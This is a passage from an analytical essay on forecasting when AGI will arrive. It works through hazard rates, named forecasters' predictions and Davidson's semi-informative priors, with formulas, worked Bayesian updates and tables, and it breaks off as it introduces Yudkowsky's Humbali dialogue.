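A popular argument for a thick late tail is economic and doesn't assume that AGI will be banned or is impossible. Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that the growth behind recent AI progress could not last much beyond 2030. Companies had been increasing the computing power used to train the largest models more than fourfold each year. Better algorithms made that computing power about three times as effective each year, so "effective compute" was growing roughly twelvefold a year. Todd expected shortages of money, chips, electricity and new researchers to begin slowing this growth around 2030. He thought that either AI would reach AGI by about then or progress would probably slow significantly. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made a similar case in 2025, expecting the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030.

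Suppose AGI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, and a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each further tenfold increase. At the recent growth rate of twelvefold per year, or 1.08 tenfold steps, each year gets a 5.4% chance. If growth slows to 1.5-fold per year after 2030, a tenfold step takes nearly six years and each year gets only 0.9%. The yearly chance falls because compute grows more slowly, even though the forecaster has no new evidence that AGI is unachievable.

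The premise that growth must slow is hard to dispute. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year by the end of 2031, which is close to the output of the whole world. By then, either AI will be doing most of the world's paid work or revenue growth will have slowed. Lifland and Kokotajlo both say in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that they expect growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would slow progress if AI itself did none of the research.

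The exact timing is a separate question. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that all four drivers he had named were still working in October: larger base models, training them to reason, giving them longer to think, and software that lets them act as agents. His estimates for the end of 2026 had been too low. Investors have not run out of money yet either. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), released in August, Patel and his guest, the analyst Dylan Patel, discussed total AI capital spending of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade. They also asked whether the borrowing would set off a sovereign debt crisis, which is the kind of limit Todd's argument depends on.

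The weaker premise is that progress will slow when these inputs do. Dwarkesh Patel had stopped believing this by November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, because automated research can replace the inputs that are running out. He cites METR, an evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

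AI's progress in mathematics also changed Patel's mind. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics, but he thinks this matters much less in AI research, where a laboratory wants recipes that work and can test them by experiment. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, two years earlier. If progress mostly comes from persistence and from connecting known ideas, machines that are good at both may be enough to produce it.

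Benson-Tilsen replied to this kind of argument before the 2026 results. Suppose one part of a job takes half the time and two others take a quarter each. Speeding up the first part until it takes almost no time doubles the overall pace, and speeding it up further adds almost nothing. He thinks it matters whether AI speeds up every part of research, including the search for really new ideas. METR's result doesn't settle this, since the pace would also double if AI had taken over half the work and left the other half alone. The speed of the change is better evidence for Patel. If the pace doubles again within a year, the part that AI cannot do must be smaller than a quarter of the original work.

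Experiments are another possible limit, because automated researchers still need computers to run them. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, with Lifland's parameters, better research judgement alone does not produce runaway improvement, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, successive doublings get faster. Lifland and colleagues have since found that events moved faster than the model predicted. They estimate that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive version had assigned that outcome a probability of less than 4%.

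Even if Patel is right, the hazard rate still peaks, and automated research makes the peak higher. If AGI had not arrived several years after laboratories automated their research, that would be good evidence that something important was missing, and the hazard rate would then fall steeply.

On Benson-Tilsen's view, the hazard rate could also recover after a slowdown in spending. He considered AGI more likely in 2037 than in 2027, partly because the success of language models was distracting researchers from more basic questions about intelligence. He expects some of them to return to those questions if scaling stalls, though he doubts that everyone who leaves language model work would do so.

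The long-run level of the hazard rate matters more for the year 3000 than its peak does. Suppose the rate is 5% per year at the start of 2031 and halves every decade. It then adds up to only 0.72 over all future time, so someone who has reached 2031 without AGI should put the chance that it never arrives at e<sup>−0.72</sup>, or 49%. A forecaster might choose that curve to express a slowdown without noticing that it puts about half her probability on "never". If the rate instead stops falling at 0.5% per year, the chance of reaching the end of 3000 without AGI is about 0.5%. For the rate to keep falling towards zero, people would have to give up AI research almost completely. A slowdown after 2030 is a good reason for a thicker tail in the second half of this century and the next, but it gives little support to dates after 3000.

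### Late percentiles from named forecasters

Some forecasters known for early dates have very long late tails. A commenter in a 2026 online discussion gave the AI Futures Project's 80% intervals for superintelligence as 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland. The project defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin by which the best humans exceed the median professional. AGI would come earlier, so each forecaster's 90th percentile for AGI should be no later than the end of their interval for superintelligence.

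The written forecasts from December 2025 put a more modest probability on the tail. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050, so his combined probability for "never", a lasting ban and every date after 3000 is at most 6%. An essay describing his curve for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks puts the 90th percentile after 2050, which leaves a probability of at least 10% that such AI won't exist by then. The two figures may differ because they use different thresholds, since the project uses "AGI" loosely for a group of milestones.

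Lifland's written percentiles are for an automated coder, a system that could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085. The model's own 90th percentile was 2062. He lengthened the forecast by hand, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages, so much of the tail rests on his judgement. The project's forecasters run the model into the 2050s and beyond, but say they would never confidently extrapolate its main trend for thirty years. A 90th percentile of 2195 is better evidence of their uncertainty than of anything in particular happening in the 2190s.

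The group's later forecasts are narrower in scope. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, state that from August their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The tail therefore excludes bans, pauses and political delays, which a forecast for the actual world would have to include. Halstead still lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which roughly doubled the probability of a later date. In November, on the same assumption, the group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their December 2025 tails are therefore out of date, though the November evidence does not bear directly on the chance that AGI proves impossible.

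Ege Erdil's late tail came from doubt about models based on computing power. In the 2023 dialogue that Habryka arranged, Erdil gave a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and find that these models had captured most of what mattered. In that case, he would roughly have shared Cotra's forecast. If not, he saw no other clear path to AGI and fell back on the long timescales that suit a technology people believe possible but have no concrete plan for building. His forecast is a mixture like the one above, but with a vague second component.

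Erdil's dates have moved earlier since then. In 2025 his median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. By November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, as reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026). He also gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. If Erdil's two milestones are treated as the same event, which is not quite accurate, his hazard rate is about 11% per year until the end of 2028 and about 4% from then until 2040. His numbers therefore have the early peak that Todd's argument predicts, but they do not include a late percentile.

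### "Almost certainly no later than 2030"

Other forecasters leave almost no late tail. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI systems would be like a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 "and almost certainly no later than 2030". His threshold is at least as demanding as AGI. If "almost certainly" means 95%, the remaining 5% has to cover every other outcome, including delays from technical failure, war, regulation or a financial crash, and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Someone who shared Davidson's 10% probability that AGI is impossible could not accept this bound, however fast she expected research to move.

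Researchers had by then worked for 69 years without success, and just under six years remained until the end of 2030. The repaired Laplace rule gives a probability of 6/75, or 8%, which is odds of 6 to 69. If "almost certainly" means 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the method of the previous section shows that Amodei's evidence needed a Bayes factor of about 220. The factor is about 100 if the phrase means 90%, and about 1,100 if it means 99%. Starting the count in 2000 reduces the factor for 95% to 79.

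Amodei did have strong evidence. For years, each tenfold increase in training compute had brought a steady gain across many tests. In 2023 GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a set of difficult science questions, and by late 2024 OpenAI's o1 answered about 70% of them correctly, roughly as well as people with doctorates in the relevant fields. Companies had found that models could produce their own training material by solving problems with checkable answers, and the companies had the money for several more years of growth. Amodei could also see unreleased work at his own company, though outsiders can't say how much weight that deserves.

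But most of this evidence would look the same if AGI were coming in 2033 or 2038. A factor of 220 implies that fewer than one in 200 histories in which AGI arrives later or never would have looked like February 2025. Steady gains from scaling and a breakthrough in reasoning are surely more common than that in histories where AGI takes ten or fifteen years. The evidence is very useful for ruling out 2100, but much less useful for distinguishing 2030 from 2035.

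Doubt about current methods also limits how confident Amodei can be that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. Suppose he would be certain of it if those methods lack nothing essential, and would return to the prior's 8% if something essential is missing. To reach 95% overall, he could put the chance that something is missing at no more than 5.4%.

Benson-Tilsen's case against confident short forecasts is largely about that chance. By AGI he means a mind that can work out how to work things out, and so can affect the world in the same way humanity has. He accepts that AI progress would be rapid if every necessary input were growing. Money, chips and staff are growing, but he thinks original thinking about intelligence has grown only a little, because many new researchers work on similar things and adding people barely speeds up ideas that have to come in sequence. He also distrusts the feeling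 that nothing stands in the way, since seeing no obstacle doesn't mean there is none, just as seeing no reason for a bridge to fall doesn't mean it will hold weight.

He thinks people make a related mistake when they name a missing ingredient and treat the first working example as the whole thing. Self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, produced superhuman game-playing programs. Much richer forms of it occur in evolution and in children, and he sees no reason to think researchers are close to those. He thinks language models' concepts come mostly from human writing and stay fixed, while people keep rebuilding theirs. He would think AGI was much nearer if a model began producing new concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a comparable rate.

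His numbers are less extreme than his criticism might suggest. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3–10% chance within about 10 to 15 years, when the repaired Laplace rule gave about 16% for the middle of that range. His evidence therefore had to shift the odds against early arrival by a factor of between 1.7 and 6, much less than the shift Amodei's forecast required. Later he put the chance by 2045 at around 20%, slightly below the 23% that the rule gave in 2025.

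The 2026 results count against Benson-Tilsen's view but don't refute it. A solved Millennium Prize problem is not a new field of mathematics, and he had said beforehand that AI would do impressive things wherever a problem needed few new concepts. Patel replies that models may not need new concepts to automate AI research, and could then find whatever they lack. But in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he concedes again that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work, and that GPT-6 cannot automate all white-collar jobs.

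Amodei's bound looks more reasonable at the end of 2026 than it did when he wrote it. Mowshowitz quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and suggests that readers would have done well to read a predicted six months as six to eighteen. Stretching Amodei's deadline by up to the same factor of three would move it to as late as the end of 2042, although a rule that worked for forecasts of a few months may not work for one of six years. Erdil's figures, with the same constant 4% hazard rate from 2029, give a chance of about 26% by the end of 2030. Anyone who says 95% at the start of 2027 has only four years left, and the factor needed against the no-success prior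 has risen from 220 to about 330.

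## Replacing ignorance with information

The last two sections measured forecasts against the repaired Laplace rule, which leaves out what people already knew in 1956. They had some idea how long hard research projects take and how rarely an invention changes the way everyone works, and an informed prior includes this knowledge from the start. Davidson designed his semi-informative prior for an imaginary forecaster who went into isolation in 1956. Since then she has received only a yearly note of how many researchers and how much computing power the field had, and whether AGI had arrived.

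### Four inputs and a formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's picture of repeated trials with a constant but unknown chance of success, p. The forecaster makes four choices:

1. A start date. Failures before it do not count. He mostly uses 1956.
2. A definition of a trial. The simplest is one calendar year.
3. A first-trial probability, written 1/N. This is the chance that the first trial succeeds, which Laplace's rule fixes at 1/2.
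4. A number of virtual successes, v. The larger it is, the more slowly failures lower the estimate.

After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

E(p) = 1 ÷ (N + n/v),

where E(p) is the average value of p according to the forecaster's beliefs. With N at 2 and v at 1, this is Laplace's rule.

Davidson's central choice is a first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/364. If it didn't arrive that year, the chance in 2022 was 1/365, and so on. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive in any of the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving 363/379, or 95.8%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 4.2%.

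With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is exactly 50%. Someone in 1956 who used a first-trial probability of 1/300 would therefore have given AGI even odds of arriving by the end of 2255.

Failures change a forecast less when the forecaster did not expect quick success. Sixty-four failures reduce Laplace's 1/2 to 1/66, but they reduce 1/300 only to 1/364. For the same reason, the start date has little effect. Starting in 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy a machine with the estimated computing power of a human brain, raises the 4.2% only to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the view that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.22%, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the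 seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 trials and the result is 3.1%.

Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking which updates looked sensible. Suppose someone initially estimates the chance of success at 1/100 and then sees 50 failures. With 0.1 virtual successes, her estimate drops to 1/600, which is an overreaction, because 50 failures are unsurprising when the chance is 1 in 100. With 10 virtual successes, it falls only to 1/105. One virtual success gives 1/150 and half of one gives 1/200, and Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

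### Where 1/300 comes from

Nobody can observe AGI's first-trial probability, so Davidson estimates it from four reference classes. He gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the work, for example, physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930 but had built an atomic bomb by 1945, and engineers went from no sustained powered flight before 1900 to a Moon landing in 1969.

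A list of successes leaves out the projects that failed. Taken at face value, a median of 75 years would imply a first-trial probability of 1/76. To allow for the missing failures, Davidson's conservative estimate gives such a project a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. His optimistic estimate is 50% within fifty years, or about 1/50. He would also give at least a 5% chance of success within the first fifty years, which sets a lower limit of about 1/1000.

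Another reference class consists of technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counts two in 10,000 years, the Neolithic Revolution and the Industrial Revolution, which gives an annual chance of 1 in 5,000. But he assumes that such developments are more likely in years with more technological progress, and progress is much faster now than in ancient times. With that assumption, the annual chance in 1957 is between 1/130 and 1/40, which is 38 to 125 times higher. The estimate therefore depends far more on the assumption about progress than on the historical count. AGI is only one of the technologies that might transform society, so its own annual chance should be no higher than this estimate.

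He also counted ten other technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 and that could be transformative. He expected fewer than 0.5 of them to succeed within a decade, which led him to an upper limit of 1/100 for each. The last class is notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians have resolved about 1 in 170 per year. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson gives it the least weight because developing AGI is probably not much like proving a theorem.

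He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single guess, without using a formula to combine the reference classes. He thought others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. The range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. Two of the classes supply only upper limits, so together the classes help more to limit the range than to locate its centre. The 1/300 is essentially a cautious estimate from the class he trusts most.

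### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people or a hundred thousand are working on AI. In a second version, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He justifies this with a standard economic model of research, in which the level of technology A improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L × A<sup>φ</sup>.

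Here L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. If φ is below 1, as the historical data suggest, A is proportional to R<sup>1/(1−φ)</sup>, where R is the total number of researcher-years. With φ at 0.5, for example, A grows with the square of R, so 1% more research raises A by about 2%. If each 1% gain in technology has a constant chance of producing AGI, so does each 1% gain in total research.

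Next he converts years of AI research into ordinary calendar years. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so he treats 4.3% growth as one ordinary year. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, which makes each year of AI research worth about 2.6 ordinary years. This gives 164 failures by 2020 and another 41 trials by 2036. The chance of success is 41 ÷ (299 + 164 + 41), or 8%, about twice the calendar-year figure. The faster rate adds both past failures and future trials, but the extra failures have little effect on a forecaster who starts at 1/300.

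A third version counts compute, meaning the number of calculations used to train the largest AI system so far. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run that year costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

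He also tried three methods based on biology. In the first, he assumed a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much compute as a human brain does in thirty years, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. In the second, he assumed a 50% chance by the time a run matches the compute of all animal evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations, and ignored failures to develop AGI before runs reached 10<sup>21</sup>. In the third, he spread 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>41</sup> and left 20% for anything beyond. Averaging all four methods gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

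Davidson's lower spending case, of $100 million, is already out of date. It allowed for only a 2,200-fold increase in the size of the largest run over sixteen years. The largest run in 2020, for the language model GPT-3, used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. If the largest run has since grown fourfold a year, in line with the rate Todd described, it reached about 10<sup>27</sup> operations by the end of 2026, a 4,000-fold increase in six years.

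### Weighting the versions

For his central estimate, Davidson gives 30% to each of the three versions and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusts these weights according to the probability of AGI by 2020 under each version.

He uses the example of a button to show that leaving the weights fixed would be inconsistent. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to the theory that each press has an even chance of making a sound, and 50% to the theory that the button never makes one. The first press then has a 25% chance of making a sound. If she kept her weights fixed after every silent press, she would give each of the first three presses a 25% chance, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound. But she also believes there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of at least one can't be more than 50%.

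The same adjustment penalises early optimism about AGI. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20% probability to AGI being impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the failures up to 2020 raise this to 23%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, they raise it to 67%, and her forecast for 2036 is 5.9%, lower than the 7.9% that 1/50 would give. Davidson finds such a large increase implausible and takes it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

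| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low and high cases also differ in their start dates and in their assumed growth rates for research and spending. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives more points on the central curve, about 6% before 2030 and 11% before 2050. The years before 2030 receive more probability than the following twenty because research and compute were growing unusually fast.

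### Both ends of the calendar-year version

The table applies both endpoint tests to the calendar-year version at the start of 2027, after 70 failures. It uses one virtual success and assumes that AGI is possible. The second column shows what a forecaster in 1956 would have expected of the first ten years.

| First-trial probability | First ten years, seen from 1956 | Next minute | Next year | Median wait | After 3000 |
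|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 91% | 1 in 38 million | 1.4% | 71 years | 6.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 1 in 89 million | 0.59% | 169 years | 15% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 1 in 195 million | 0.27% | 369 years | 27% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 1 in 560 million | 0.09% | 1,069 years | 52% |

The informed priors pass the early test for 1956, since a 3% chance of AGI within a decade was a sensible belief at the time. For 2027 they may now be too low. In 2021 Davidson thought the framework's near-term forecasts were too high because the best systems were so far from AGI, but few people who follow AI would call 0.27% too high for 2027. The lower starting point also means that anyone who expects AGI soon needs stronger evidence. Starting from the 1/300 prior, a forecast of 95% by the end of 2030 needs a Bayes factor of about 1,750, compared with 330 from the repaired Laplace rule.

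Lowering the probability of early arrival to a believable level raises the probability of late arrival. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability that AGI arrives after the year 3000 is four times what Laplace's rule gives. If we also start with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, which rises to 12% after 70 failures, the probability that it arrives after 3000 or never is 36%.

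With one virtual success, the chances of very early and very late arrival both depend on b, which is N − 1 plus the number of failures so far. The chance that AGI arrives in 2027 is 1/(b + 1), and the chance that it arrives after 3000 is b/(b + 974). A forecaster who wants only a 1% chance of arrival after 3000 needs b to be about 10, which implies a 9% chance of arrival in 2027.

Whether the fat tail is a fault depends on how one uses the prior. The forecaster in isolation has no evidence that AGI takes less than a thousand years, so she has little reason to rule out a longer wait. But the 1/300 prior assigns a 23% probability, based on no particular obstacle, to hazard rates below 0.07% per year. At those rates, AGI would more likely than not still be absent at the end of 3000.

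The reference classes do not support the 27% probability of arrival after 3000 either, because they mainly concern the first century of research. An exponential curve with the same 25% chance in the first century gives 4.5% by 2036, almost the same as Davidson's 4.2%, but only 6% after 3000. Changing the number of virtual successes also hardly affects his forecast for 2036 but greatly changes the probability after 3000. With N at 300, that probability is 43% for half a virtual success, 17% for two and 6% for ten. Davidson had no strong intuitions about the tail and did not use it to choose his inputs. The 27% is therefore acceptable only as a starting point for someone with no other evidence.

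### Growth that stops, and an end date

Counting researchers or compute instead of calendar years makes the tail even fatter. Davidson calculated that, seen from 1956, the probability that AGI takes more than 1,200 years is 20% using calendar years. Using researcher-years, it is 56% if the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until about 2100 and then stays constant, and 34% if it grows by 12.9% a year instead. Once the number of researchers is constant, each further 1% increase in total research takes longer than the last, so trials become less frequent. The probability that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years is still 41% in the first case and 28% in the second.

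Compute has a more serious problem because the largest training run may one day stop growing. Suppose five doublings of compute equal one doubling of research, N is 300, and the largest run grows fourfold a year. The chance of AGI in 2027 is then about 1.2%, more than four times the calendar-year figure. But if the largest run grows another trillion-fold and then never grows again, the chance that AGI has not arrived stays at about 80% forever. The late test shows that this version assumes research makes no progress unless compute grows, an assumption that looked harmless over sixteen years.

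A forecaster might instead believe that AGI will very probably exist by the time compute reaches some end point, such as the compute of evolution. Davidson warns that his formula handles such beliefs badly. Suppose AGI needs at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a forecaster is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10<sup>40</sup>, and each tenfold increase is a trial. With one virtual success, the formula puts more than half the probability below 10<sup>23</sup>. If she becomes 95% sure, it puts nearly half below 10<sup>21</sup>. The formula always leaves a long tail, so it can shrink the tail beyond 10<sup>40</sup> only by moving probability to the very beginning.

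He recommends a log-uniform distribution for such cases. His runs from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> and initially gives each tenfold increase a 4% chance of producing AGI, with the other 20% set aside for AGI needing more than 10<sup>41</sup>. If training runs have reached 10<sup>27</sup> without AGI, the fourteen remaining increases hold 56%, and adding the 20% gives 76%. The next tenfold increase then has a chance of 4/76, or 5.3%, and the probability beyond 10<sup>41</sup> is 20/76, or 26%. This is close to the 27% from the calendar-year version, but here it depends on the 20%, which the forecaster chose and can change without much effect on the early end. If she sets nothing aside, the distribution rules out AGI needing more than 10<sup>41</sup>.

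### Objections to the trials

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum version of Epoch AI's explainer, called the framework useless, arguing that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" and that no sensible probability can be assigned to one or determine whether later trials succeed. Davidson can describe the framework without that term. In Appendix 12 of his report, he treats it as a family of curves for the total effort that AGI requires. With one virtual success, the first-trial probability simply sets the median. Someone who cannot say how likely AGI was in 1957 can still say how many years of research she would have thought necessary for a 50% chance of AGI. This answers the objection that the first-trial probability has no clear meaning, but her estimate is just as subjective.

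A constant chance per trial is also unrealistic, because AGI probably needs several advances. Davidson tested this with models in which AGI requires several independent parts, keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25%. With one part the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%, with two it is 5.4%, and with a hundred it is 6.9%. Requiring more parts makes success less likely in the first decades, so more of the 25% falls later in the century. The pattern was somewhat stronger when the steps had to happen in order. With ten steps, the annual chance overtakes that of the simple model after about fifty years.

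These models also do better at the late end. Given 70 years of failure, the probability of arrival after 3000 is 20% with two parts, instead of 27%, and about 16% with ten. A forecaster can therefore make the early end more believable without adding probability to the late end by changing the shape of the curve instead of only lowering the first-trial probability.

The agreement about 2036 depends on not knowing how many parts remain. If three independent parts are known to be missing, and each has the 20% chance of arriving by 2036 that Laplace's rule gives after 64 failures, the probability that all three arrive by then is 0.8%. Sceptics who name several missing parts argue this way. Their argument requires that solving one part would not make the others easier, and it uses knowledge about current AI that Davidson deliberately left out.

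In Appendix 12 he argues that no reasonable curve with similar inputs would change the 2036 forecast by more than a factor of two. He admits the argument is not conclusive and lists distributions he did not try, including the log-normal and the gamma. The claim is plausible for 2036, but it does not extend to the year 3000, where the exponential curve above differs from his by more than a factor of four.

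### Objections to the inputs

The choice of reference classes is harder to defend. Reviewers suggested others, such as difficult business problems and ancient ambitions like immortality and teleportation. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should also work for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and treatments that extend life faster than people age. Davidson chose his upper limit of 1/100 partly in response to this worry. Applied to ten new technologies at once, a first-trial probability of 1/300 predicts about 0.5 successes in the first sixteen years, which is not absurd. For wilder goals, such as finding the philosopher's stone, he would use a lower first-trial probability, an earlier start and more weight on "impossible". These adjustments are reasonable, but they show how much the result depends on judgement.

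*Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a general complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions. Another academic reviewer thought that the chance of success would change after each breakthrough, or if a government turned against AI research. He also doubted that a single probability should represent such deep uncertainty, since a coin known to be fair and a coin nobody knows anything about would get the same probability. He would have kept a set of weighted distributions and chosen actions that limit regret.

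Davidson's reply gives an example where this matters. Five distributions have equal weight, and only one puts AGI near. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. Investing has an expected value of 0.6, so someone who maximises expected value does not invest. But the greatest possible regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone who minimises the greatest regret invests. Davidson agreed that this deserved further work. The disagreement is about how to act on the distribution, and it does not change the 8%.

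### When an informed prior is worth the trouble

An informed prior matters most when the record is short compared with how long such projects usually take. In the formula, the record outweighs the prior only once n/v exceeds N. For AGI, with N at 300 and one virtual success, that will not happen until 2257. Laplace's rule and the 1/300 prior currently give probabilities for the next year that differ by a factor of five. After 3,000 years of failure, the choice between them would hardly matter, because they would give 1/3002 and 1/3300.

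Knowing typical durations helps for the same reason. In Davidson's example, Laplace's rule predicts that a building that has stood for a month will last about another month, but we know that buildings usually last for years. If many close analogues all took a similar time, a forecaster should use those times directly instead of modeling trials. A forecaster who has only loose analogues, as with AGI, can still check what a formal rule would have predicted at the start. Laplace's rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI by 1966, which is enough to reject it even if no one can agree on a replacement.

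Strong direct evidence makes the choice of prior unimportant. If a phone's maker has announced its release date, a forecaster can predict the release without a reference class. For AGI, suppose one forecaster starts with a 1.5% chance by 2036 and another with 9%. These are roughly the chances implied by first-trial probabilities of 1/1000 and 1/100. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 20 would raise their estimates to 23% and 66%, which are still far apart. A factor of 1,000 would raise them to 94% and 99%.

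### Adding what has happened since 2021

Davidson left out how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving, so that others could add this evidence. If the evidence has a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of AGI by 2036, the prior odds of 8 to 92 become 160 to 92, and the probability rises from 8% to about 63%. But the 8% dates from the start of 2021 and includes the chance of AGI arriving in years that have since passed. Davidson calculated that it falls to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025. The same Bayes factor raises 4.6% to 49%.

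A forecaster should update only on evidence that the prior has not already counted. Two of the three versions of the prior count larger training runs and more researchers as trials, so these should not be counted again. Expert forecasts add some evidence, but they are mostly other people's interpretations of the same results. A forecaster also cannot give each benchmark its own factor and multiply them, because a model that is good at mathematics will probably be good at programming too.

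The remaining evidence concerns the gap between AI and human performance and how quickly it is closing. In 2021 Davidson wrote that AI was nowhere near human performance at tasks such as scientific research, running a company and writing a novel. The mathematical results of 2026 and AI's growing share of the research at Anthropic show that the gap in science has narrowed. AI's share of research is also evidence about the rate of progress. The remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more examples than people do, are only weak evidence against AGI by 2036, because they would also be common ten years before AGI.

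A factor of 20 means that the evidence is on average twenty times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. This is an average over very different futures. The table takes the central estimate, removes the years up to 2025, and gives the evidence an illustrative likelihood for each period, relative to arrival by 2036.

| Arrival | Prior | Relative likelihood of the evidence | Posterior |
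|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2036 | 4.6% | 1 | 50% |
| 2037–2049 | 3.1% | 1/2 | 17% |
| 2050–2100 | 9.3% | 1/10 | 10% |
| After 2100, or never | 83% | 1/40 | 23% |

These likelihoods give an overall factor of about 21, nearly all of it due to the last row. Like Amodei's evidence in 2025, the new results hardly distinguish between neighbouring dates, but they count heavily against AGI being centuries away, because in most such futures AI would not be doing research by 2026. If the likelihood in the last row were 1/10, the probability of AGI arriving after 2100 or never would be 54%, and the probability of it arriving by 2036 only 30%. At 1/200, these would be 6% and 61%. A likelihood of 1/10 seems too high, because it would require AI as capable as today's to be only ten times rarer in histories where AGI takes at least another 74 years, or never comes, than in histories where it arrives within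 ten years.

The same evidence does very little to separate dates in the last row. AI that does mathematical research in 2026 is about as surprising if AGI arrives in 2500 as if it arrives in 3500. A forecaster who makes this update can therefore cut her probability for "after 3000" by about the same factor as the rest of the row, but her original curve still determines its share of the row's remaining probability.

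## Deciding how wide the distribution should be

A forecaster can choose a sensible prior, update it correctly and still doubt the result, because the likelihoods that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2036 were rough guesses and the method behind them may contain a mistake she has not noticed. Many people would tell her to widen the distribution. She can do that by adding probability to early dates, late dates or both, and each choice needs its own reason.

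### Humbali's argument

On one common view, doubt should always move the distribution later. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gives this view to an invented character called Humbali. The dialogue attacks a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy in which Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power AI would need with quantities from biology and arrived at a median of 2050. Yudkowsky expected AGI well before then. Humbali tells him to move towards 2050 simply because he might be wrong, and argues as follows:

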